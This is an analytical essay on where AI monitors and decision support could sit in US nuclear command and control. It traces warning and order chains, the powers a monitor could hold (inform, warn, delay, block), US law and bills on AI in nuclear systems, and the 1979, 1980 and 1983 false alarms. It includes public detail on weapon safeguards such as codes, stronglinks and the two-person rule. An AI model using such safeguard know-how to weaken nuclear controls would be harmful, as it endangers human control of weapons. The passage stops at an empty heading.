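# Where automated monitoring and AI decision support should sit in a nuclear command hierarchy

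## How warnings go up and launch orders come down

A nuclear command hierarchy is the people, procedures and equipment through which a state's leaders learn of an attack and control their nuclear weapons. Specialists call this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Signs of an attack travel up the warning chain, from satellites and radars through warning centres to the national leader. The leader's decision travels down the order chain, through command centres to launch crews and weapons. Mistakes can occur in either chain. A warning centre may report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm), or a crew may receive a launch order that nobody should have sent (an erroneous order).

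Computers have helped run these chains since the 1950s, and armed forces are now looking for places to use AI. One possibility is a monitor, an automated system that checks a warning, an order or an action for signs of error and can flag, delay or block it. Another is decision support, software that summarises information, estimates likelihoods or proposes options for the person who decides. Where either should sit depends on who works at each level, what they know, how many minutes they have and what they can stop.

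Most of the public evidence concerns the United States. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They all support the president, who alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

### From the sensors to the president

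The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System would detect a missile attack first, by the heat of the rocket engines. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, put detection within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland then track the missile. Other sensors detect nuclear explosions and estimate their location, altitude and yield. An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes to reach the United States, so if the president is to decide before it lands, every level that passes warnings up or launch orders down must share that time.

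Operators at a sensor site are well placed to tell whether their own instrument is working, and they can question its data. They cannot cancel another site's report, and the next level up is responsible for combining the reports.

That level is the warning centre of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, divides the work into four steps:

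1. Surveillance: the sensors detect, identify and report events.
2. Correlation: analysts and their systems combine the sensor data with intelligence on anything that might be hostile.
3. Warning: automated displays show the events, and staff hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to test whether the information is valid.
4. Assessment: the NORAD commander judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress.

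Staff at this level know more about the quality of the evidence than anyone above them. They also apply the rule of dual phenomenology, under which two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, should confirm the same event. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes the rule as a mandate and connects it with two false alarms, from a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980. The Department of Defense uses softer wording, saying that two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation" and make the assessment as credible as possible. On that wording, the rule governs how much confidence an assessment deserves but does not limit what the president may do with it.

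The NORAD commander can therefore stop a false alarm by judging the evidence invalid, but has no weapons to launch after judging it valid. Hays traces this separation to the Cold War, when NORAD assessed attacks and the Strategic Air Command held the bombers and missiles, an arrangement meant to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. The separation is less complete now because the commander of US Strategic Command, which replaced the Strategic Air Command in 1992, both controls the long-range nuclear forces and validates missile warnings for areas outside North America.

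The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive an assessment over an emergency conference. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the US military's doctrine for nuclear operations, says the president may draw on recommendations from the secretary, the chairman, the commander of Strategic Command, regional commanders and allies. The briefing covers the chances of achieving national or military aims with nuclear weapons, and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal consequences. By this point the discussion has moved from whether a radar track is real to what the country should do, although anyone on the line can still ask whether the track is real.

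Before the president decides, advisers can argue, ask for another look at the data or recommend waiting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces says that once the president has decided, they must transmit and implement the order. The president can stop the process by not giving an order.

The half-hour limit applies only to a decision to launch before the incoming missiles land. The United States also pays for aircraft that can serve as command posts, and for communications that can work through a nuclear attack, so that a president can give the order afterwards. A president may also consider using nuclear weapons in a conventional war when no missile is in the air. A ten-minute check would be ruinous if the president had to decide before missiles landed, but the delay might go unnoticed in a conventional war.

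### From the president to the weapons

The launch order goes first to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where staff turn it into an emergency action message and send it to the forces. This short coded message carries the order and the authorisation the crews need. Strategic Command's Global Operations Center in Nebraska also sends such messages to missile crews, submarines and bombers. If an attack destroys the fixed centres, aircraft take over. One E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, stands ready to take off within minutes as a command post for the president. The smaller E-6B can relay orders to all three kinds of force, and can itself launch the land-based Minuteman III missiles if the ground crews' control centres are out of action.

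Staff in a command centre know what the president has ordered and whether the order is authentic. They can hold back a message that fails authentication or does not match the order, but they have no authority to hold back a valid message because they doubt the warning behind it. They also have to work quickly, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff measure the responsiveness of nuclear forces by the time from the decision to strike a target to the detonation on it.

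The launch crews come next, and their information is narrower still. In the published accounts, the attack assessment goes to the president and senior leaders, and the message goes to the crews. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the handbook's chapter on safety and control, sets out what each crew lacks until that message arrives:

- A land-based missile crew needs a launch code from outside.
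- A submarine crew needs an authorisation code from outside before it can launch its missiles.
- A bomber crew needs an outside code for the circuit that readies its bombs and cruise missiles for arming.

These codes and the two-person rule guard against an unauthorised launch, meaning one that nobody with legal authority ordered. The rule requires at least two screened and trained people to be present wherever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. A Minuteman launch also normally takes votes from two separate crews. A crew can therefore stop a message that does not authenticate or a colleague who acts without a valid one, but it has little basis for recognising a valid message that rests on a false alarm.

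Response times differ greatly among the three forces. Land-based missiles are on continuous alert and respond fastest. Commanders can call a bomber back during the hours it takes to reach its target, but they cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch.

The weapons are at the bottom of the hierarchy, where no one is present after launch and the remaining checks are physical. Some weapons carry a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming without the right code. Modern warheads also have two independent switches, called stronglinks, between the firing system and its source of energy. The first opens only to a unique pattern of electrical pulses that signals human intent. The designers do not allow the weapon to store that pattern, so a person has to enter it. The second opens when sensors detect that the weapon is following its expected physical course, such as a missile's climb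 out of the atmosphere and its return. A separate part, the weaklink, fails early in a fire or a crash and leaves the warhead inert. These devices can stop an accident or a thief, but they do not test the reason for an order.

### Always and never

Two demands shape every level. Positive control is the assurance that the weapons will be used when a valid order arrives, and negative control is the assurance that they will not be used without one. People in the field call the pair the "always/never" rule. (Official texts also use "positive control" more loosely, for secure custody of the weapons.)

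The military quantifies both the "always" and the "never" requirements. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a Strategic Command instruction defines a testable probability that crews will receive a valid message and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon. To meet the "never" requirement, the Department of Defense requires that the chance of a nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals stay below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. The limit in an accident is one in a million.

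The two demands conflict because a check that can refuse a bad order can also refuse a valid one. Suppose a valid order has to pass five independent checks, and each check wrongly refuses one valid order in a hundred. The order then gets through with probability 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95 per cent. A false block occurs when a monitor refuses or delays a valid order. Conversely, a second route to the weapons, such as an aircraft that can launch missiles from the air, makes a valid order more likely to arrive but also gives the military another route to guard.

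Both aims shaped the hardware. In 1961 the Air Force developed the Emergency Rocket Communications System to serve "always". It would have broadcast launch codes from a missile in flight if the leadership could not transmit them by other means. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, some of President Kennedy's advisers felt that control of the forces was slipping. The crisis prompted or hastened the spread of permissive action links, which serve "never".

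Cortino and Murphy describe the two outcomes as opposed, which is true of an added lock or an added vote, but some measures help both. A president who is confident that an order can still reach the forces after an attack has less reason to act on the first warning, so a sturdier command post can strengthen "always" and make the decision less rushed.

A mistaken launch order can still meet both official standards. Hays gives the usual definition of negative control as no use without explicit presidential authorisation. If a false alarm persuades everyone up to and including the president, the resulting order is explicit and authorised. When the codes match and the crews perform well, the system has officially worked. The safeguards on the order chain protect strongly against an unauthorised launch, but by design they do not check whether the president was right. Protection against a false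 alarm therefore rests almost entirely on the people between the sensors and the president.

### What machines already do

Automation came to the warning chain first. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which the United States began in the early 1950s to defend against Soviet bombers, was one of the first computer networks. It connected early-warning systems with the centres that directed fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. The Distant Early Warning Line, a row of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle, followed in 1957, but its radars could not detect the intercontinental missile the Soviet Union had developed by then. The Air Force finished a missile-warning radar system in 1961, and infrared warning satellites supplemented it from 1970.

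Detection and tracking remain the most automated part of the hierarchy. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning technology as semi-automated, which fits the handbook's account of automated displays that people confirm by voice. Strategic Command also keeps computer models for nuclear targeting, so planners already work with computer estimates before a crisis begins. At the far end of the order chain, some weapons have a protection system that destroys critical parts when it senses tampering, without any human action.

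The automatic devices on the weapons can only prevent a detonation or permit one that people have already set in motion. In every official account, people carry out the steps between the displays and the launch keys, where they judge whether an attack is real and decide whether the country should respond.

The United States is replacing much of the equipment around those people. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. New infrared satellites will replace the present ones until a larger number of satellites in lower orbits can take over. New communications satellites and successors to the E-4B and E-6B aircraft are in development. Very-low-frequency receivers will bring emergency action messages to bombers, missile control centres and command posts. Hays stresses a less visible change from analogue to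 digital components. This change matters for automated monitoring because software can check a digital message or data stream directly. The official aims include better attack assessment and more advanced decision support.

### What Strategic Command wants from AI

Strategic Command has led the NC3 enterprise since 2018, so its wishes carry weight. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) points out that the command's 2025 statement to Congress was the first with a section on NC3 and AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, called AI central to modernisation, for collecting and processing data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions. He also promised to keep a human "in the loop" wherever an action is critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the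 promise beyond the launch decision to the warnings that lead up to it.

Admiral Richard Correll, the commander in 2026, has taken the same position in less precise terms. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), he said that AI lets staff "accelerate decision loops" and that for nuclear capabilities the command would "maintain a human-in-the-loop for decision-making". In August he spoke at an intelligence conference in Tampa, which Breaking Defense covered in *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* gives the fullest account of the AI plans. Under those plans, AI would flag signs of change long before a human analyst could spot them, give leaders more warning, and supply decision-support tools and wargames that model missions quickly, but it would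 not replace people in key decisions.

In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers suggest that AI could help lower in the command hierarchy by getting orders to their destination quickly and securely. Humans would be in the loop or at least "on the loop", which usually means they supervise a system that acts unless they intervene.

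In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of communications from command authorities and the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. Correll's plans are consistent with this, since they would put AI mostly in the warning chain and alongside the people who decide. The plans aim to provide faster and fuller information, and Correll did not propose a system that could hold up a warning or an order in either the interview or the reported speech.

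## What a monitor could catch, and what power it could have

A monitor could have the power to delay a warning or an order, though Strategic Command's plans don't include this. Whether it should have that power depends on which mistakes it could detect from its place in the hierarchy and what would happen if it were wrong.

### Four errors and where they begin

A mistaken launch could begin in four ways. A sensor or warning centre may raise a false alarm that persuades the president to give a genuine order. The president may make a bad or unlawful decision without a false alarm. Command-centre staff may garble a message or send one by mistake. Or a crew may launch without an order.

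A monitor cannot catch an error that begins after its own position. Four invented cases show why:

- A monitor checks the infrared data as they leave the satellites and finds them sound. An operator in the warning centre then loads a simulated attack onto the live displays, much as a training tape caused the false alarm of 1979. Commanders see hundreds of missiles, but the monitor has no connection to their displays.
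- A monitor in the warning centre reports, correctly, that no missile is in the air. The president is losing a conventional war and orders a nuclear strike anyway. The order does not depend on a warning, so the monitor's report does not affect it.
- An AI adviser helps the president think through a crisis, and the president decides to wait. A command-centre officer who is preparing an exercise sends a live message in place of the practice one. The message never passes through the adviser.
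- A monitor checks every message that leaves the command centre. A submarine crew somehow obtains the code it needs and prepares to fire without a message, so the monitor has nothing to check.

To catch an error, a monitor must come after it and have something to check it against. It can check a false alarm against data from other sensors, a garbled message against the order the president gave, and a crew's action against a record of whether any order exists. A device on a missile comes late enough to stop all four errors, but in the first two cases it would receive only a valid code.

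A leader's bad decision is the hardest error to check, wherever the monitor sits. Software could in principle check an order against the law, but there is no similar standard for identifying a lawful order that would be disastrous. An objection to such an order would rest on the monitor's estimate of the consequences, which would conflict with the president's.

### Early is not the same as high

A monitor meant to stop errors early belongs near the top of the hierarchy for orders, which start with the president, but near the bottom for warnings, which start at sensor sites where the staff are junior.

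| Place, in order of time | Rank | Error that can begin there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor site | Low | False alarm |
| Warning centre | High | False alarm |
| President and advisers | Highest | Bad or unlawful decision |
| Command centre | Middle | Garbled or mistaken message |
| Launch crew | Low | Unauthorised act |

A monitor beside the president is therefore near the start of a garbled message's path but near the end of a false alarm's. By the time a false alarm reaches the monitor, it has passed through the sensor site, the warning centre and the emergency conference, and several senior people may have accepted it.

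A monitor placed higher in the hierarchy would also need more authority. A program that holds back one radar's report overrides a few operators, while the other sensors go on reporting. A program at the top, where launch orders begin, would need the power to block an order from the president.

### Four powers

A monitor could have any of four powers. It could inform, by showing its result to people who check it. It could warn, by interrupting people when the result crosses a threshold. It could delay a warning, an order or an action for a set time. Or it could block any of these altogether.

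Suppose the NORAD commander has a program that compares satellite and radar tracks and estimates the chance that a fault caused an attack report. Suppose also that in one real attack out of a hundred, it wrongly finds a fault.

If the program can only inform, it puts a wrong figure on a screen, and the commander weighs it against the sensor sites' voice reports. If it can warn, it sounds an alarm, and the commander may lose a minute dealing with it. If it can delay, it might hold the assessment for three minutes, more than a tenth of an intercontinental missile's flight. If it can block, the president receives no assessment from NORAD in one real attack out of a hundred.

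All four versions run the same code at the same desk with the same error rate, but the harm from an error grows with the monitor's power, from a distraction to the loss of the warning. The military would need far stronger evidence of reliability before certifying the version that blocks. The benefit grows too, because a hurried commander can overlook a correct figure on a screen but not a block.

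The boundaries between these powers depend on time and on who can override the monitor. A ten-minute hold that begins when the missiles are eight minutes away is effectively a block, while a block that the commander can lift in five seconds is closer to a warning. A proposal for "a monitor at NORAD" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how long any hold lasts and who can end it. Even a monitor that can only inform can have more power than it appears to if people accept its output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

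None of the four powers would let a monitor start a launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative divides the possible uses of AI in NC3 into communications and early warning, decision support, and automated retaliation, and finds that their implications "vary dramatically". Automated retaliation is the use that most legislators and diplomats have tried to prohibit. Their texts are much less clear about the opposite danger, a false block, in which a monitor that can only stop actions stops a legitimate one.

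### What "human in the loop" settles

Officials usually promise that a human will stay "in the loop" when AI is used in nuclear systems. General Cotton gave Congress this assurance in 2025, using a sentence from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* recounts that the review's drafters wanted some language on AI and put the sentence in a paragraph about unintended escalation. The promise covers actions that inform a president's decision as well as those that carry it out.

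The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, defines "human in the loop" as a human authority making the final decision. This definition rules out a machine that launches by itself, but all four errors can still happen under it because none requires such a machine. In the simulated attack, a human president makes the final decision based on a false alarm. In the cases of the reckless president and the rogue crew, the human in the loop is the source of the error.

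It also leaves unclear which powers a monitor could have. A monitor that can only inform, warn, or impose a delay that someone can end clearly leaves the final decision with a person. A block that nobody can override is harder to classify. Officials who promise a human in the loop rarely say whether "the final decision" means the decision to launch or the decision on what finally happens. Under the first reading, a human has made the decision and the monitor has only prevented its execution, but under the second, the machine has made it.

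The phrase "human in the loop" also doesn't specify which human. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes nuclear use as the intended result of a process involving many interdependent systems. That process may take minutes if leaders plan to launch on warning, and days or weeks otherwise. An analyst who approves a filtered radar picture is a human in the loop, and so is an officer with a launch key. The word "informing" in the 2022 sentence covers the analyst, but the sentence sets no standard for what the analyst must be able to check.

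Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) worried less about AI outputs that people can validate without time pressure than about outputs that support a rapid decision and that people cannot validate. This distinction is more useful than whether a human is in the loop. Even with a human involved both times, the same attack estimate might be acceptable in a slow conventional crisis but unacceptable when missiles are fifteen minutes away.

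### Section 1638 and the Lima statement

The main US law on the subject, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a short section of the annual defence authorisation act. It contains a statement of opinion, called a "sense of Congress", and a statement of policy. In the opinion, Congress takes a favourable view of AI and names three opportunities: stronger security for strategic communications and early-warning networks, more efficient planning that lowers the risk of collateral damage, and better modelling of how weapons function. Congress also asks for particular care that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

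Under the policy statement, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The statement protects the validation of commands, positive human action in carrying out a president's decision, and the functionality of weapons systems.

The advocacy group Encode helped develop the section. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the section as allowing AI in early warning and communications while keeping final authorisation human. Both claims go slightly beyond the wording. Congress welcomed AI for the *security* of warning networks, which clearly covers software that detects intruders but less clearly covers software that judges whether an attack is real. The human actions the section protects are those that execute a decision after it has been authorised.

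A positive action is something a person has to do, not something they fail to prevent, so a launch that went ahead unless an officer intervened would breach the principle. A monitor that could only stop a launch would not breach it, because people would still have to turn every key.

The clause on validation is more ambiguous. An AI check that catches forged messages would strengthen a safeguard. But if it sometimes rejected valid orders, a critic could argue that it compromised the validation of commands, and a supporter could answer that people can override the check. Congress did not define "compromise". It also wrote "should not" and set no penalty or procedure for approving or refusing a system.

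In Lima in November 2024, a few weeks before the act became law, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats this as the same policy as positive human action, but the Lima statement concerns the leader's decision, while section 1638 concerns what happens after it. Neither requires a human check on the warnings that come before the decision. Of the three commitments, only the 2022 sentence covers those warnings, and it is executive policy that a president can change.

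### What later bills and talks added

President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes the act's main nuclear provisions, such as a permanent minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles and faster work on a sea-launched cruise missile. None of the provisions it describes concerns AI. The act does create a committee on the future of AI in the Department of Defense, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027.

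In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft act for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require military AI to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. If those rules applied to a nuclear monitor, they would be a reason not to give it a block that nobody could override.

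US Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would ban the use of AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would ban that use and also ban using AI to select nuclear targets. The committee left out the ban on target selection.

A program that holds up a launch does not decide to initiate one, so the committee's ban would not apply to it. Whether it takes part in "execution" depends on its design. If the missile can fire only after the program approves, a lawyer could argue that the military is using AI to execute the launch, even though the program's purpose is to prevent mistakes. Gillibrand's bill exempts AI that protects weapons systems and military networks from malicious cyber activity. That exemption could cover a monitor that rejected forged orders,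 but not one that questioned a genuine order.

Gillibrand's bill also comes closest to specifying the conditions for a "human in the loop". The person accountable for each high-consequence use of AI would need training in how the system fails, the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override it and, as far as technically feasible, information on the basis for its outputs. An under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would have to approve the system after realistic tests. This would begin to fill a gap noted at the 2025 workshop, where participants knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to extend AI in NC3.

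The texts also differ in the technology they cover. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) notes that nuclear-armed states already use older, rule-based forms of AI in NC3, and that deep learning raises larger problems. Section 1638 refers only to AI and machine learning, so a simple rule that flags any disagreement between two sensors may fall outside it. The Senate committee's ban also covers autonomous technology, which makes it harder to avoid by calling a system ordinary automation.

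The Arms Control Association judged it uncertain whether the Senate draft would win final passage, and the House committee approved a pared-down version. Congress had enacted neither by the start of December 2026.

International commitments have stayed general. According to the workshop report, four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made political statements by 2025 that humans should control nuclear decisions, but they had not agreed on what that meant. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states or, failing that, having leaders make their own declarations. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) recommends that the European Union raise the matter within the treaty and at the REAIM summits,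 a series of conferences on responsible military AI. Having more states endorse human control would not settle what a monitor may do. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards.

### Which powers remain open

All these texts point against a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own. They leave most monitors open, including some powerful ones:

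| Level | Inform or warn | Delay or block |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and warning centres | Open; section 1638 favours AI that secures warning networks | Open in law; the 2022 policy calls for a human in the loop |
| President and advisers | Open; Gillibrand's bill would ban AI that selects nuclear targets | Doubtful if nobody can override it, since the Lima statement reserves the decision for humans |
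| Command centres | Open | Open if it does not compromise the validation of orders |
| Launch crews and weapons | Open | Open if it does not compromise how weapons function; the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills might ban a required machine approval |

The legal limits are weakest in the warning chain. A program that withheld a true warning from the president would not affect the human actions covered by section 1638, because the president would have given no order to execute. It would also comply with the Senate committee's ban, because it would not have decided to launch anything. Yet it could determine whether the president ever faced the decision that the Lima statement reserves for humans.

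## The argument for intervening early, before an error spreads

Legislators have left the warning chain almost open to monitors, and the usual case for monitors would put them there, as close as possible to the point where an error begins. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A false alarm or an erroneous order reaches more people and more weapons at each step.
2. People further along know less about its origin, and their training is to act on it.
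3. The available minutes run out as it travels, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.
4. Someone who checks early can consult more evidence.
5. Therefore the check belongs early.

"Early" again refers to time, not rank.

After a false alarm in November 1979, US defense secretary Harold Brown summarized the argument in a memorandum to President Carter. The key point, he wrote, was that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". The memorandum is in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a file from Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown was describing people and duplicate data lines, not AI. The alarms of those years are therefore evidence about early checking in general, and they support some of the argument's premises much better than others.

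### How the minutes go

A missile from a submarine stationed well forward can reach the United States in about fifteen minutes, half the flight time of an intercontinental missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The disarmament group Global Zero (2020) puts satellite detection at one minute after launch. Radar confirmation takes longer. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) expected coastal radars to detect submarine missiles within minutes and northern radars to detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later.

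Nobody knows how long officers would need to confirm a real attack. In November 1979 they took just under six minutes to reject a false one, by Harold Brown's account. At the other end, missile crews can launch within 60 seconds of receiving the message, according to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, and Andrew Brown of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies allows two minutes for the launch process. Together these figures give a rough budget, in minutes:

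| Step | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight | 30 | 15 |
| Launch to satellite detection | 1 | 1 |
| Judging whether the attack is real | 6 | 6 |
| Launching the land-based missiles | 2 | 2 |
| Left for reaching and briefing the president, and for the decision | 21 | 6 |

Staff need part of the time in the last row to find the president, perhaps wake him, connect his advisers, explain the options and confirm his identity, which leaves him less time to think. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that in an intercontinental attack the president would have at most ten minutes to decide.

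Officials of the period worked with similar numbers for the shorter flight. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) recounts that the Pentagon telephoned Odom in October 1979 about a submarine missile off Oregon, which turned out not to exist. He wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) gives eight minutes as the shortest flight, which is less than the nine minutes needed for detection, judgement and launch.

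Submarine crews need about twelve minutes to launch, but they can do so after the attack because the enemy cannot easily find their boats. The deadline exists because the enemy can target the land-based missiles in their silos, the leaders and the command posts. Hart and Goldwater added that the enemy's submarine missiles would arrive first and could destroy many of the radars and command posts, so the period of full information might end well before the intercontinental missiles landed.

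### How far an alarm could climb

Around 1980, an alarm moved up through three kinds of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared data at four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and began taking steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president.

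Hart and Goldwater counted these conferences from January 1979 to June 1980. Officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, for instance when something other than a missile gave off similar heat, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference. Duty officers therefore settled nearly every possible threat at the lowest level, as proponents of early intervention recommend. But no attack took place in those eighteen months, so we cannot tell from the count how often they would have dismissed a real one.

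### November 1979: a simulated attack on live displays

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, and the computers sent it automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the warning did not look like a local glitch, because it appeared at all four US command posts and resembled the attack that officers had rehearsed. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, so they began the alert procedures.

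An operations officer in the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the president. Officers there and at SAC already doubted the alarm because some sensor data reached them directly, without passing through NORAD, and within sixty seconds they saw anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally and detected no missiles. Harold Brown wrote that the conference rejected the alarm within six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes from when the data first appeared.

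Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts disagree about the nuclear forces. Harold Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had gone on higher alert. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) describes a full alert of both forces. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he had a motive to reassure.

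Keeping simulated attacks off the live warning system is about as early as an intervention can be, and it needs no monitor. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's 1979 false alarm occurred when output from test software somehow moved to the live display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the popular story, in which a technician loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. The NORAD commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

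### June 1980: a faulty chip

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff could see no missiles. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as his instructions required on any indication of an attack. The display cleared and then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

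Within minutes, all four command posts had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedure, the conference also triggered protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after the NORAD commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

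The fault was in a 46-cent chip in the communications equipment, which handled the data after NORAD's computers had analysed them. To test its lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending out. On 6 June engineers looking for the fault reproduced it, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time officers kept the alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

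One of these alarms may have come closer to the president than the conferences suggest. Robert Gates, later CIA director, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979 and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of night fits the June alarm, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November one. If his account is right, the alarm passed by private telephone line beyond the level where the official conferences had stopped it.

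Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. They defended starting the bombers' engines as a prudent way to save the aircraft if the attack had been real. In 1985 GAO officials told Congress that the false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible, since a bomber crew can react prematurely without anyone being near a launch order.

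### September 1983: Petrov's judgement

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch in a Soviet early-warning bunker outside Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the system mistook reflected sunlight for missiles and reported five incoming from the United States. The Soviet leadership was primed to believe such a report. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1981 the KGB had made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike its main objective, and that in 1983 senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike to varying degrees.

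Petrov decided the alarm was false. Sankaran writes that he reported it as false, while Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025) says he did not inform his superiors at all, although Soviet doctrine required it. In both accounts, the watch officer's judgement ended the alarm well below the General Staff.

Petrov had little evidence that the alarm was false. By his own later account, the satellites had reported the missiles "with the highest degree of certainty". He had a gut feeling, did not want to be responsible for a third world war, and reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 had working sensors that contradicted their displays, but neither account of Petrov's decision mentions contradictory sensor data. If the United States had opened with a small strike on the Soviet leadership, his reasoning would have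 led him to dismiss a real attack.

### Does an error spread step by step?

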